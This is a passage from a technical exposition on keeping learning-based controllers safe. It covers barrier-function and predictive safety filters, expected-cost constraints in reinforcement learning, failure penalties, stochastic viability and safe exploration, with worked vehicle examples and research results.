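To use a barrier function, a designer needs only one controlled invariant set inside K, in the form h(x) ≥ 0, and a limit on how fast h may fall. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number, the condition is

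ḣ ≥ −αh.

The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the set, where h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. If h always fell as fast as the condition permits, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. Any other permitted path stays on or above that curve. Nagumo's condition restricts motion only at the boundary, whereas this one also restricts it as the system approaches the boundary.

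When the controller proposes an action u*, the filter applies the action u that solves

minimise |u − u*|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

A proposal that already satisfies the condition goes through unchanged. In many machines, the state's rate of change is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the action and a part proportional to it. The condition is then linear in the action u, and finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly.

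The spare distance, h = d − v²/(2b), works as a barrier function for the vehicle. Since it changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), the condition for a moving vehicle becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At d = 50, v = 20 and b = 8, h is 50 − 400/16 = 25. With α = 0.5 per second, the largest permitted acceleration is 8 × (0.5 × 25/20 − 1) = −3, so the vehicle must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the driver wants to coast, the filter brakes at 3 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 5 m/s², the filter does nothing. With α = 1 per second, the limit is 8 × (25/20 − 1) = 2, so the driver may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The two filters protect the same set of states and differ only in how quickly they let the vehicle use up its spare distance.

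Many functions that look sensible are not valid barriers, because the available actions must be able to satisfy the condition at every state in the set. Suppose the designer requires the vehicle to stay at least one second from the wall at its current speed, so that h = d − v with d in metres and v in metres per second. Then ḣ = −v − a, and at the edge, where h = 0, the condition is a ≤ −v. A vehicle 20 metres away at 20 metres per second would have to brake at 20 m/s². Its brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², so it can satisfy the condition only at speeds up to 8 metres per second.

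Finding a valid h is the hard part of the method for a complicated machine with limited actuators. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, avoid it for linear systems with convex constraints. They start from a convex controlled invariant set, which existing software can compute for such systems, and measure how far one would have to shrink or stretch it to put the current state on its edge. One minus this factor is a valid barrier function, equal to 1 at the origin and 0 at the edge. In discrete time, their condition in its simplest form is

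h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − s)h(x(k)), with s above 0 and at most 1.

With s = 1 the system only has to stay in the set. With s = 0.1 it may lose at most a tenth of its margin at each step.

A Hamilton–Jacobi value function V can also serve as h. Borquez and colleagues prove that V works with any α if it is smooth, so the designer can change α during operation without solving the equation again. But V can have a kink, where it has no gradient, such as when a robot heading straight for an obstacle could escape equally well by turning left or right. They used the gradient from one side or a smooth, conservative approximation of V at such points.

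### Correcting early or at the last moment

As α grows, a barrier filter behaves more like one that acts only at the boundary of the set. Suppose the vehicle starts 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the driver only wants to coast. A filter that acts only at the boundary lets the vehicle coast for 1.25 seconds, covering 25 metres. It then brakes at the full 8 m/s², and the vehicle stops at the wall 3.75 seconds after the start. The filter with α = 0.5 starts braking immediately at 3 m/s², builds up to about 4.9 m/s² and then eases off. After 3.75 seconds, the vehicle is still more than four metres from the wall and moving at about 3.5 metres per second.

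The boundary filter leaves the driver more freedom, because it permits every action until the vehicle reaches the edge of the kernel. At that point full braking is the only viable action left, and it may be far from what the driver wants, so the correction is abrupt. A barrier filter narrows the choice gradually, so its corrections start small, but it also blocks actions from which the vehicle could easily have recovered.

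Borquez and colleagues compared these filters on the blimp, which had to reach a target among spherical obstacles. The boundary filter was the quickest to compute, but it switched the controls abruptly between their limits and did so a moment too late, so the blimp cut slightly into an obstacle. With α = 4, the blimp passed close to the obstacles without touching them, while with α = 0.75 it took a long, curving detour. The researchers recommend gradual correction with a high α.

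More freedom does not always improve performance, either. In their rocket example, where the filter steers towards a landing pad, the total cost fell as they raised α to about 1, then rose slightly as they raised it further. The task controller had used its extra freedom to get into positions whose correction added to the total cost.

### Predictive filters and backup plans

At every step, a predictive filter searches for a plan of T actions that keeps every state in K and ends in a terminal set. The terminal set is a small controlled invariant set that the designer already knows, such as the states in which the vehicle is at rest. Among the plans that satisfy these constraints, the filter chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the action the controller proposed. It applies that first action, discards the rest and plans again from the new state.

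If the model is exact, a filter that starts with a safe plan will always have one. Suppose the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{T−1} ends in the terminal set, and the filter applies u₀. The system is now in the state that the plan predicted, so the remaining T − 1 actions still lead to the terminal set. Once there, the terminal set's own controller has an action that keeps the system inside. Adding this action to the end gives a full safe plan of T actions, though it may be far from what the controller now proposes. The same argument applies at every later step.

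The size of the protected set depends on the planning horizon. With a two-second horizon, the vehicle can slow by at most 16 metres per second, so the filter cannot certify a speed of 20 however far away the wall is. With a three-second horizon, it can certify speeds up to 24, as long as there is room to stop. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, note that as the horizon goes to infinity, the predictive filter recovers the largest controlled invariant set.

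A designer can fix one backup controller in advance and simulate what it would do, instead of searching through plans. A state counts as safe if the simulated path stays in K and ends in the terminal set. He, Alan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* that the smallest margin along such a path can itself serve as a barrier function for a larger set. The machine may never execute the backup plan, because the plan only has to exist for the current state to be viable. The quality of the backup limits the size of the set. If the vehicle's backup brakes at only 4 m/s², the filter will hold the vehicle to 20 m/s at 50 metres, although its brakes could stop it from 28 m/s. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech thesis, studies how a better backup makes the filter less conservative.

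*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of the idea so far, on a modified F-16 fighter with a human pilot. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without changing its altitude. The filter predicted this turn with an eight-variable model and calculated the smallest safety margin along it. It then blended the pilot's commands with the backup's, giving the backup a weight of e^(−βh), where h is the margin and β a positive constant. The backup therefore had almost no influence far from the limits and complete control at zero margin. This blending needs neither an optimiser nor the gradient of h, which would have been slow to compute for an aircraft.

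In one test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed within those limits. Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024 and count all 14 points as successes.

### Size of the set, model and cost

The table compares the three methods in their basic forms.

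| | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set protected | The whole kernel, up to numerical error | Usually a smaller set | A set that grows with the horizon towards the kernel |
| Model needed | Dynamics and disturbance limits over the whole region | The effect of each action on h, and a valid h | Dynamics over the whole horizon, and a terminal set |
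| Work beforehand | Exponential in the number of state variables | Finding h, often by expert design | Finding a small terminal set |
| Work at each step | Looking up V and its gradient | A small optimisation over one action | An optimisation over a whole plan |

The methods are hard to use for different reasons. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability needs the most computation in advance, and Wabersich and colleagues put its usual limit at fewer than six state variables. A predictive filter avoids most of this advance computation but has to solve a larger problem while the machine is running. For nonlinear dynamics that problem is usually non-convex, so an optimiser may not find the best plan in time. A barrier function is quick to use, but somebody has to find one first. Wabersich and colleagues ran their filter on an electric motor drive that needs a decision every 150 microseconds, and the slowest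 decision took 28.04 microseconds.

Researchers have recently tried to get the large set without the grid. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained a neural network to approximate V for a racing car with eight state variables. They concentrated the training data on trajectories that only just stay on the track, because these define the edge of the safe set. With a small network and little training, this cut the failure rate in simulation from 0.66 to 0.3. On a real car with a human driver, the filter took about 3 milliseconds per step and kept the car on an oval track. It slowed the car from 13.5 metres per second on the straights to 9.7 at the start of the turns, before the driver was in any trouble.

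Even with longer training, the best failure rate in simulation was 0.08. A learned V can be wrong about which states are doomed, and a filter that relies on it will then be wrong too. The car's success on one track is good evidence that the method is practical, but it does not provide the guarantee that an exact V would give.

### What the guarantee assumes

People who build safety filters often present them as a way to make any learner safe, and a theorem partly supports this claim. If the system starts in a controlled invariant set and the filter works as designed, the system stays in K whatever actions the learner proposes. The learner may be untrained, mistaken or even hostile, as the F-16 pilot was instructed to be. The theorem guarantees only that the system stays in K, so a filtered learner may still do its task badly. It also depends on assumptions about everything except the learner,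 and a learner rewarded for speed will tend to spend its time near the edge of the controlled invariant set, where small errors in those assumptions matter most.

The model's errors must stay within the disturbances that W allows. Suppose the filter assumes brakes of 8 m/s², but the road is wet and they deliver only 4. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, the vehicle needs all of its braking power to stop in time. The filter with α = 0.5 requires braking of only 3 m/s², and the one with α = 1 would still let the driver accelerate. A driver who does only what either filter requires will immediately lose the ability to stop in time. Designing for the wet road avoids this, but it means driving more slowly on a dry one.

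The filter needs accurate measurements of the state. Many proofs assume that measurements are perfect, as Borquez and colleagues did in their experiments with a wheeled robot. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and its measured distance from a wall is 25 metres, which puts it exactly at the edge of the kernel. If the true distance is 24 metres, a boundary filter will brake as hard as it can, and the vehicle will still hit the wall at 4 metres per second. A designer who knows the largest possible measurement error can add it to the margin. If the error has no known limit, as when the sensors miss an obstacle altogether, the filter's decision has no sound basis.

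The actuators have to be strong enough to carry out what the filter requires. The one-second gap fails for this reason, and a valid barrier may too once the brakes have worn. The actuators also have to respond as the model predicts. In the F-16 tests, Singletary and colleagues tried to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g by keeping the commanded load within that range. In their model, the actual load lags the command and never overshoots it, so this should have been enough, but the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g. The excess was harmless and the test counted as a success, but the aircraft did leave the constraint set.

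The filter also has to respond in time. If the boundary filter reacts a tenth of a second late at 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels two metres too far and will hit the wall at about 5.7 metres per second. A filter that updates only at fixed intervals has the same problem on a smaller scale, which is why the simulated blimp clipped an obstacle. On their wheeled robot, Borquez and colleagues made the filter act slightly before V reached zero. If a predictive filter's optimiser runs out of time, the filter can follow the rest of its previous plan, which is still safe if the model is right.

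If one of these assumptions fails while the machine is running, the filter may find no action that meets its constraint. Didier and Zeilinger report that unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise often cause this in predictive control. Engineers commonly respond by softening the constraints, so that the optimiser can still return an action even if it violates them, at a penalty, but the guarantee is generally lost as soon as a violation occurs. Some newer filters, including those of Didier and Zeilinger and of Wabersich and colleagues, restore part of the guarantee by steering the system back into the safe set from a larger region around it. This helps when the system can survive crossing the limit, such as a maximum speed or motor current, but not when failure is absorbing, as it is for the vehicle at the wall.

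## Why a limit on expected cost is a different requirement

A safety filter corrects the learner from outside. Researchers in reinforcement learning more often put safety into the learning problem itself, by limiting a policy's average cost. The standard form of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. A policy can satisfy this limit and still fail occasionally, which viability forbids.

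### A budget for cost

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget B. If r_k and g_k are the reward and the cost at step k, the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …] ≤ B.

E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later amounts count for less. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) assigned a cost of 1 to each step their agents spent in an unsafe state.

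Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways to write a safety constraint and explain why this one is so popular. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can combine them. It sets a price λ for each unit of cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and trains an ordinary agent on the reward r − λg. It then adjusts the price:

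λ ← max(0, λ + η × (expected cost − B)),

where η is a small step size. If the policy overspends, the price goes up, and if it underspends, the price comes down.

The multiplier λ always lags behind the policy. Achiam and colleagues saw this in a simulated four-legged robot, which stayed within its cost limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Its cost then rose sharply before λ could adjust. With this method, only the policy at the end of training has to meet the limit.

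Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget as well. At each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the best estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within B and the new policy's action probabilities within a distance δ of the old ones. It recalculates λ each time. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

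They proved that the expected cost after an update exceeds B by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any one state. This guarantee is weak, because with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the bound is about 1,400ε, while the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The algorithm did much better than its bound in simulation, where the cost settled near the limit for a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. However, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that in practice the method's cost tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, because the cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the boundary.

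Many successors exist, and *CSPO* (2026) sorts the current methods into primal-dual, augmented Lagrangian, penalty and trust-region types. They differ in how well they enforce the budget, but even a method that enforced it perfectly would still allow any behavior that stays within the budget.

### Meeting the budget and still crashing

Suppose each episode is one drive towards the wall, and a crash has a cost of 1 while everything else has a cost of 0. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. If B = 0.01, a policy that crashes in one drive in a hundred meets the budget exactly. If the drives are independent, the chance of completing a hundred of them without a crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

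Discounting can make the budget much looser. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the discounted cost, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step stays within a budget of 0.01. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on probabilistic safety filters, notes that practitioners often discount cost less than reward, which reduces this problem.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during learning meets the budget. But that probability is the chance that learning goes as planned, and the budget limits only average cost, so the theorem does not limit the cost of any single episode.

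It helps to write the three main requirements side by side:

- **Expected cost:** the average total cost of an episode is at most B.
- **Failure probability:** the chance of leaving K at any step up to a horizon T is at most δ.
- **Every state:** the system is in K at every step, without exception.

Viability imposes the last of these. The first two are the same for the vehicle because a crash ends the episode and has a cost of exactly 1, but in general they differ. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so limiting the number also limits the probability. Wachi and colleagues explain that researchers use this inequality because limits on failure probability are very hard to solve directly. However, it can restrict the failure probability more than necessary. If a robot that leaves K usually spends ten steps outside, holding the expected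 number of unsafe steps to 0.01 holds the failure probability to about 0.001, which may reduce reward considerably.

Averaging over time errs in the opposite direction. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability of staying safe throughout with the average probability of being safe at each step, and notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for a high probability of staying safe throughout. A robot that leaves K for one step in every 100-step episode is safe 99 per cent of the time, yet it fails in every episode. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 per cent over 100 steps, the designer must require an average of at least 99.99 per cent.

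Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of failure directly. Their algorithm classifies each episode as a success or a failure and keeps the estimated failure rate under a limit as the policy improves. They trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. However, small probabilities take a lot of data to estimate. By their formula, estimating the failure rate to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 120,000 episodes per update, and estimating how the rate changes with the policy may take more. They acknowledge that their practical version does not satisfy all of the theory's assumptions.

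A limit on total cost can be a viability requirement if it applies to every episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. If the remaining charge is part of the state and K requires it to be at least zero, this is an ordinary viability problem. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that a limit on the total cost of every episode is equivalent to a limit at every step on the cost the agent may incur, given how much of the total remains. A limit on expected energy use averages over trips, so it would let the car run flat on half of them if it used little enough energy on the others.

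### Constraining the worst moment

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the total cost with the worst violation that lies ahead. Let c(x) again be negative exactly when the system has failed, and let V^π(x) be the lowest c that the system will meet from x onwards if it follows the policy π. Then

V^π(x) = min{c(x), V^π(x′)},

where x′ is the next state under π. An agent can learn V^π from experience in much the same way as it learns expected reward. The Hamilton–Jacobi value describes the safest possible policy, whereas V^π describes the policy that is learning the task.

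The agent maximises reward subject to V^π(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state in the viability kernel. Since the agent does not know the kernel in advance, Yu and colleagues give each state its own penalty weight λ(x), which a neural network learns. In a viable state, the weight can settle at a finite level once the policy is safe there. In a state outside the kernel, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the weight climbs to a preset cap, and the agent largely ignores reward and tries to keep the violation as small as possible.

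They tested the method on three kinds of simulated task. The simplest was a point on a line with limited acceleration. They could compute the kernel numerically for this task, and the learned set matched it closely. In the second, a quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended above and below the permitted band of heights. The reachability method learned to follow the circle within the band, and its final policy had no violations. A method built on barrier functions was also safe, but its quadrotor only flew back and forth horizontally. Agents with an expected-cost limit or a fixed penalty earned more reward by leaving the band. In the third kind of task, agents steered around obstacles using simulated distance sensors. The reachability method violated the constraints least and earned about as much reward as the others, or more.

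This is good evidence that the choice of constraint affects what an agent learns, although the barrier method might have done better with more carefully chosen parameters. Yu and colleagues' method assumes deterministic dynamics and does not make training safe. They report that it explores the edge of the kernel and so commits more violations early in training. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a related worst-case value when an adversary chooses the disturbances.

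### How large a penalty has to be

A simpler approach is to subtract a large penalty when the agent fails and train it as usual. Engineers have long guessed how large this penalty should be. *Safe Value Functions* proves that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty is enough. The dynamics must be deterministic, the rewards must be bounded, failure must be absorbing, and there must be a maximum time T within which every doomed state leads to failure. The agent must also start in the viability kernel.

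The proof compares the best that a doomed agent can hope for with the worst that a viable agent has to accept. From a doomed state, the agent can collect at most some amount G of discounted reward before it fails. It then pays the penalty p after at most T steps, so the penalty reduces its total by at least γᵀp. Its prospects are therefore no better than G − γᵀp, which the designer can make as low as necessary by raising p. An agent in the kernel can always avoid the penalty, so it can secure at least some amount m whatever p is. Leaving the kernel is never worthwhile if

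p > (G + D − m)/γᵀ,

where D allows for any extra reward on the step that leaves the kernel.

In theory, raising the penalty p beyond the threshold does no harm. Every optimal policy already stays in the kernel and incurs no penalties, so a larger p changes neither its total reward nor the ranking of the viable policies. The penalised agent therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises reward under an absolute ban on failure.

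For example, without a penalty, the best policy for the driver whose reward is speed was to accelerate into the wall from 50 metres away. Suppose the vehicle has a top speed of 40 metres per second, brakes at up to 8 m/s² and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per second. From any doomed state it will hit the wall within 40/8 = 5 seconds, having earned at most 50 before then. A viable driver can always secure at least zero by stopping. Since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, any penalty above 50/0.59, or about 85, makes every crash worse than stopping. The best policy is then to drive fast and brake just in time.

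The longer failure takes to arrive, the larger the penalty has to be. If γ = 0.9 and failure comes 20 steps after the last choice that could have prevented it, discounting reduces the penalty at the time of that choice to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its full value. The penalty therefore has to be about 8 times as large as it would be for immediate failure. For a delay of 50 steps, it has to be about 194 times as large.

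*Safe Value Functions* illustrates this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses reward while driving to the far end, gains reward while falling off the near edge, and breaks when it hits the floor. For one choice of shelf length and robot speed, the penalty threshold is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. It is therefore better to penalise the earliest recognisable sign that failure is unavoidable, such as leaving the shelf, than to penalise the impact. Achiam and colleagues did something similar by adding a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

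A badly designed reward also raises the threshold. In a simulated satellite with γ = 0.6, the penalty only had to be above zero when the satellite earned a reward of 1 for reaching a stable resting point in orbit. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the right height at any speed, it could also collect reward in states where failure was already unavoidable, and making the optimal policy safe everywhere in the kernel required a penalty of 111.

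In practice, large penalties can prevent an agent from learning. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on their four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best policy but does not guarantee that a learner will find it. A learner that receives heavy penalties early may stop exploring, and very large penalties can also make the optimisation numerically unstable.

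In the theorem, the values of doomed states don't affect the values of viable ones. But a neural network tends to give neighbouring states similar values, so a huge negative value just outside the kernel can spoil its estimates just inside. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case. It recommends using the smallest penalty that works, and augmented Lagrangian methods look for one by adjusting the penalty as they go. The theorem also covers only agents that maximise reward alone. Many algorithms add a bonus for varied action, which can change which policy is best.

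Penalties are still a serious option. *Safe Value Functions* cites a benchmark in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimisation. This simple method also has better theoretical support than its reputation suggests when failure is forbidden outright and the dynamics are nearly deterministic.

### Noise without a limit

To define the robust kernel, the designer must specify how large a disturbance can be, but many noise models have no such limit. Under a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), very large disturbances are extremely rare but still possible. If K is bounded and each step adds Gaussian noise to the state, every action in every state has some chance of taking the system out of K, so the robust kernel is empty.

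In the earlier example, a car must stay within a metre of the centre of its lane, and its driver cancels the current offset every second. Suppose the wind's push each second is now Gaussian with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. A push of more than a metre, or four standard deviations, has a probability of about 0.00006. The car has about an 80 per cent chance of staying in its lane for an hour, but only about a 0.4 per cent chance for a day. Over an unlimited time it is certain to leave, whatever the driver does.

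The result holds quite generally. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains that, over an infinite horizon, either the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, or the probability of staying safe is zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under a given policy, the system has a positive chance of staying in K forever from some starting state exactly when K contains a set that the system, once inside, stays in with probability one. An agent facing noise therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if it can reach a region that the noise cannot push it out of, such as a garage for the car.

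Where no such refuge exists, the designer has to accept a finite horizon, a probability of safety below one, or both. In control engineering, for example, *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst-case guarantee over an infinite horizon when disturbances are bounded, but only a probabilistic guarantee over a finite horizon when they are not.

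Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, adapt the kernel to this situation. Their stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system in K up to time T with probability at least β. To compute it, they work backwards from T. The value V(T, x) is 1 if x is in K and 0 otherwise. At earlier times, V is 0 outside K, and for x in K

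V(t, x) = max over u of E[V(t+1, F(x, u, w))].

V(t, x) is the highest achievable probability of survival, and the kernel contains the states where this probability is at least β. The procedure resembles the backward iteration for the robust kernel, but averages over disturbances instead of taking the worst one, so a once-in-a-century gust gets less weight than a daily one.

Their example shows how quickly small risks accumulate. An agent must stay at position −1, 0 or 1, and at each step it has to move one place left or right. A disturbance may then push it one place further, with a 1 per cent chance of a push to the left and a 1 per cent chance of a push to the right. From either end, the agent can move back to the middle without any risk of being pushed outside on that step. From the middle, it has to move to an end, and a push in the same direction takes it outside. All three positions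 are therefore viable without disturbances, but the robust kernel is empty once disturbances are included.

Doyen and De Lara calculate a 67 per cent chance of surviving 40 steps from the middle, but their equation mistakenly lets the agent stay there when no disturbance occurs. The agent has to move to an end, so it faces the risk only about every other step, and the correct figure is about 82 per cent. Over 400 steps, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. If the designer asks for 90 per cent confidence over 40 steps, the stochastic kernel is empty as well.

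The theorem's result about penalties no longer holds once every policy carries some risk. A larger penalty then changes the best policy, because even the most careful agent has some chance of incurring it. *Safe Value Functions* predicts that penalties will harm performance in this case and recommends a limit on risk instead.

### Where expected-cost budgets fit

An explicit budget can also express a compromise that neither a penalty nor a strict filter can. *Safe Value Functions* describes an agent with two actions. One is safe but earns no reward, and the other earns a reward but leads to failure. If the budget permits failure in 10 per cent of episodes, the best policy takes the rewarding action with probability 0.1. If failure is penalised instead, the best policy always takes that action when the penalty is below a certain threshold and never takes it when the penalty is above. At exactly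 the threshold every mixture is equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one with probability 0.1. *ProSh* has a similar example in which the best policy chooses each of two actions half the time, while a strict filter would block the costly one.

Such mixtures make sense when harms are small and the system recovers from them. If a delivery robot scuffs a door frame on 1 per cent of its trips, its owner can expect about 100 scuffs in 10,000 trips and set money aside for repairs. The average describes what the owner will experience. Forbidding every scuff might force the robot to crawl through doorways or refuse some deliveries, and Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward. They also give the example of language models, whose developers limit harmful or biased output during training while trying to keep the model helpful. A limit on the average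 may be suitable for mild rudeness in that setting, but it is hardly suitable for instructions for a weapon.

When failure is absorbing, the average outcome describes a large population better than it describes any one member. The owner of 10,000 cheap drones may reasonably accept losing 1 per cent of them a year, but a passenger in an aircraft has no other flights over which to average the loss. A designer can impose both kinds of limit on the same machine. For example, the delivery robot could have a budget for scuffed door frames and a viability constraint that allows no falls down the stairs.

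## Learning where the bounds lie

A designer with an accurate model can work out in advance which actions are viable. Without such a model, the learner has to find out by trying actions, some of which may be fatal. How safely it can learn depends mainly on what it knows before it starts.

### Why a learner that knows nothing cannot guarantee survival

The argument rests on four premises:

1. At least one available action leads to failure, and failure is absorbing.
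2. For all the learner knows at the start, any action could be a fatal one.
3. The learner has to act, and doing nothing counts as an action.
4. The outcome of one action carries no information about the others.

The first three premises imply that any first action the learner takes may kill it. With the fourth premise added, the same is true of every action it has not yet tried.

A learner that chooses at random still risks destruction. Suppose a panel has ten buttons, one of which destroys the learner, and the learner does not know which. Any rule presses some button with a probability of at least one in ten, and that button may be the fatal one. No rule can therefore guarantee more than a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first press, or more than 10 per cent if nine buttons are fatal. If the panel does not change, a learner that survives can safely press the same button forever, but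 it will never learn what the others do.

The same conflict arises when agents learn over unlimited time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents whose expected future reward approaches the best achievable in every environment of a broad class. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an option it has neglected might be the best. The paper proves that every event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about, unless some course of action brings the agent arbitrarily close to a perfect score.

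Researchers usually exclude this problem from their theories by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before a learner relying on this assumption had explored them. A single absorbing state violates the assumption (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, 2026).

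The argument is valid, but very few real learners know as little as it assumes. The theorem about curious agents applies only to agents that insist on finding the best policy wherever it lies. A learner can instead settle for the best policy in the region it can explore safely.

### What a learner can know in advance

Engineers usually know at least one safe place to start, since a parked vehicle can stay parked and a drone on the ground can stay there. Without such a start, safe exploration is "hopeless", according to Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets the learner abstain in any round, which gives it a safe option every time. The paper proves that an algorithm that acts in the first round whatever situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss in the worst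 case. Its own algorithm acts only when the situation is close enough to familiar ones to rule out a catastrophic mistake.

A safe start keeps the learner alive but gives it no information about other states. To go further, the learner must generalize from states it has seen to states it has not. It can assume smoothness, meaning that similar states have similar consequences, or use a model whose errors have a known limit. A driver who knows that the brakes work equally well everywhere can test them a kilometre from the wall and rely on the result at 50 metres.

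A simulator lets the learner fail without harm, but it always differs somewhat from the real system. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) warn that even small differences can upset a neural-network policy. Training in simulation reduces how much the learner must learn in the real world, but it gives no guarantee there unless the designer knows how wrong the simulator can be.

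The learner can also ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can consult a mentor and tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. They prove that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, the rate at which their algorithm asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has a similar result for an agent that asks in unfamiliar states and transfers what it learns to similar ones.

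Finally, some failures are tolerable. A small robot that falls over in a laboratory can be back on its feet in a minute, so in practice its failures are not absorbing. Several of the methods below depend on this.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel begin with how people learn risky skills. A novice with a model helicopter at first lifts it just off the ground and puts it down again, staying low enough that it would land safely if the motor stopped. A careful skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley without a lift.

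They turn this into a rule for machines. Whenever exploration stops, which may be at any moment, the learner must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability, such as 98 per cent, given its beliefs about its environment.

The rule restricts whole policies and cannot be reduced to a list of permitted states. A slightly risky step may be acceptable once, but a learner that repeats it a hundred times may far exceed its 2 per cent allowance. The learner also needs to know the way back. Suppose it knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which. A way home exists, but any plan for returning has only an even chance of success.

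Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy satisfies the rule is NP-hard, so no fast method is known that works in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It replaces the many environments the learner considers possible with their average, then subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is uncertain. Every policy that meets this condition satisfies the original rule, but the condition also excludes some policies that satisfy the rule.

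They tested this on a simulated rover, using real height data for a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5. An ordinary explorer, which favoured unknown ground, soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to keep a 98 per cent chance of return gained more than twice as much information about the terrain in the same 15,000 steps, because a stuck rover learns very little. But too much caution also reduced learning. A rover required to keep only a 70 per cent chance of return learned almost five times as much as the one held to 98 per cent, and a rover that had to be certain of returning could not explore at all.

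The safety condition applies throughout learning, but it uses a probability based on the learner's beliefs. If the learner is confident but wrong about the terrain, its real chance of getting home may be much lower.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the learner knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Imagine someone exploring a frozen lake who must stay on ice at least 10 centimetres thick. If the thickness changes by at most 1 centimetre per metre, and a reading shows at least 14 centimetres at one spot, then all the ice within 4 metres is safe. In general, if a measured state x′ has a safety value of at least l, a state x is safe when

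l − L × dist(x, x′) ≥ h,

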